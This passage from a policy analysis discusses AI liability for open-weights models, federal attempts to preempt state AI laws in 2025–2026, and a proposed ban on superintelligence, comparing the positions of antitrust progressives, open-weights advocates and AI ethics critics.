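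Antitrust progressives want companies held accountable under existing law, but Khan praised open weights without settling who should be liable for their misuse. One remedy proposed by the Open Markets Institute would let courts order a company that broke the law to delete its data and the algorithms built from it. This would work poorly for published models, because a court can't delete the copies on thousands of other people's computers.

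The legal standard matters as much as the choice of defendant. To decide whether a company was negligent, American courts often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose the developer could have spent $2 million on safeguards that were harder to remove. If they would have cut the chance of the $50 million theft from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, they would have prevented $3 million of expected harm, and the developer was negligent not to use them. A cut to only 8 per cent would have prevented $1 million, so the developer was not negligent. Under strict liability the developer would pay the $50 million in both cases.

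Legislators have tried several ways of dividing responsibility between the developer and the modifier. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have treated anyone who spent more than $10 million substantially retraining a covered model as a developer in their own right. Removing a model's safeguards can cost far less, and the original developer would still have had duties for a model altered below that threshold.

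The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A volunteer who shares a small model would therefore be exempt, while a company that built the model into a paid product would not. Courts may have to decide whether a cloud company acts commercially when it gives away a model to attract customers to its servers. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it takes on a manufacturer's liability.

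The directive covers injury, damage to property and lost data, but not discrimination. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a program would have to rely on other laws, so even generous product liability rules would not address one of the ethics critics' main concerns.

Most US law on compensation for injuries is state law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue state product-liability claims over her son's death against the chatbot company Character.AI, and against Google as an alleged supplier of a component. The companies settled, so no appeals court decided how far up the supply chain liability extends. A federal law that overrode state law too broadly could block such claims.

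### Should Congress override state laws?

Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration have tried repeatedly since 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) covers the attempt just before December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces the attempts since then, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a proposal from summer 2026.

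| Date | Attempt | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The House passed a budget bill with a ten-year freeze on state AI laws | The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the freeze |
| November 2025 | Republicans looked for another bill to carry an override | Congress left it out of the annual defence bill |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state AI laws | The department and xAI sued over Colorado's law |
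| 20 March 2026 | The White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress had not passed one by December |
| 4 June 2026 | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development | Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats objected |
| 1 July 2026 | The FTC proposed a statement that federal rules can displace laws like Colorado's | The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no such power |
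| July 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would block new state duties in three areas | Trahan proposed in November to let stronger state laws stand |

An executive order can't repeal a state law, as EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argued. But federal pressure can work without a court ruling. Trump's order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled on the two lawsuits, Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

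Large companies and some open-weights advocates have taken the same side in this dispute. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the ten-year freeze. Andreessen Horowitz wanted federal law to govern AI development and the states to police harmful uses. Thierer had proposed a moratorium on new AI rules a year before the House passed one.

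Open developers have their own reason to want a single national rule. A closed developer that dislikes Illinois's audit requirement can refuse customers in Illinois, but a developer that publishes weights can't keep them out of one state. It may have to meet the strictest state's rules or not publish.

Ethics critics opposed the freeze, and Amba Kak of AI Now testified against it in the House in May 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, a leading developer, also objected that summer, calling a ten-year moratorium too blunt. Many state officials of both parties opposed it as well.

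Antitrust progressives have their own reasons to protect state power. In July 2026 the Open Markets Institute praised California's COMPETE Act as a step towards making the state a "global superpower in antitrust" when the Trump administration had "all but" suspended federal enforcement. Congress could override state rules on AI audits without affecting a general antitrust law, but a broad override might leave more room for dispute over whether it covered such a law.

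Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would freeze state consumer protections for three years. In return, the federal government would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Their narrower FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, but leave in place general laws, protections for children, and rules for businesses that use AI.

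Trahan's November proposal would turn the override into a minimum standard. If the federal law gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and a state gave them 24, her version would keep the state's deadline, which an ordinary override would replace. This would satisfy many critics of the freeze, but developers that publish weights would again face different rules across the country. Courts or officials would also have to decide which laws are stronger, which is difficult if one demands faster reports and another a better audit. The proposal's chances in the House improve in January 2027, when Democrats take control.

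### Should anyone build superintelligence?

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). That month Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most restrictive, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI that far surpasses human abilities and systems that have "precursor" traits listed in the bill. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

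The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Definitions matter especially to open-weights advocates, because if officials found a precursor trait in a published model, every business with a copy might have to stop using it.

AI ethics critics have long wanted bans, mostly on particular uses of AI. The EU's AI Act, for example, forbids employers to use software that claims to read workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that researchers should build systems for defined tasks, because nobody can properly test one meant to do everything. Developers who followed that advice would not try to build superintelligence, but Gebru and Torres reject the promises of an all-knowing machine that make a ban on superintelligence seem necessary. Natasha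 Lennard's complaint about distraction could apply to the bill too.

Antitrust progressives disagree about whether AI needs new rules. Wimbish and Dayen thought existing laws would do, while Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute signed a call for international red lines on AI. For people who fear monopoly, a ban has one advantage over a licence, because it gives no company an exclusive right to sell the banned technology. But a ban would leave OpenAI and Google with their data centres and customers, so it would not replace antitrust enforcement.

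The bill is also hard to reconcile with Sanders's other plan, under which a public fund would own half of each leading developer. With both in place, the government would be forbidding companies it half owned to pursue their most ambitious project. By November, Casar was describing a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. This ban would affect fewer companies, but open-weights advocates would still object if it restricted published research.

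### What the groups could do together

| Question | Antitrust progressives | Open-weights advocates | AI ethics critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should replace concentrated control? | Utility rules, break-ups after abuse and public computing; divided on public shares | Free models and more access to computing; libertarians reject public ownership | Separate clouds, chips and models in advance |
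| Who answers for a downloaded model? | AI companies under existing law, with little said about modifiers | Mainly the user who does harm | Developers, despite their disclaimers |
| Should federal law override state AI laws? | They have reason to say no | Investors and many libertarians say yes | No |
| Should some AI be banned? | No common view | Mostly no | Some uses, yes; no common view on superintelligence |

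The three groups can work together most easily when they want to stop something. Ninety-nine senators voted to remove the freeze on state laws without needing to agree on how to regulate AI. The Open Markets Institute, AI Now and the Cato Institute could all oppose a bailout without agreeing on what should happen to the failed companies. Open Markets and Cato could also oppose public shares. Nvidia and Microsoft would be unreliable partners against a bailout, because a rescue of their customers would help them too.

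The groups could also support spending on computing for universities and small developers, if they settled who would own the machines. They are much less likely to agree on liability or state law. On state law, ethics critics and antitrust progressives are closer to safety campaigners than to Andreessen Horowitz.
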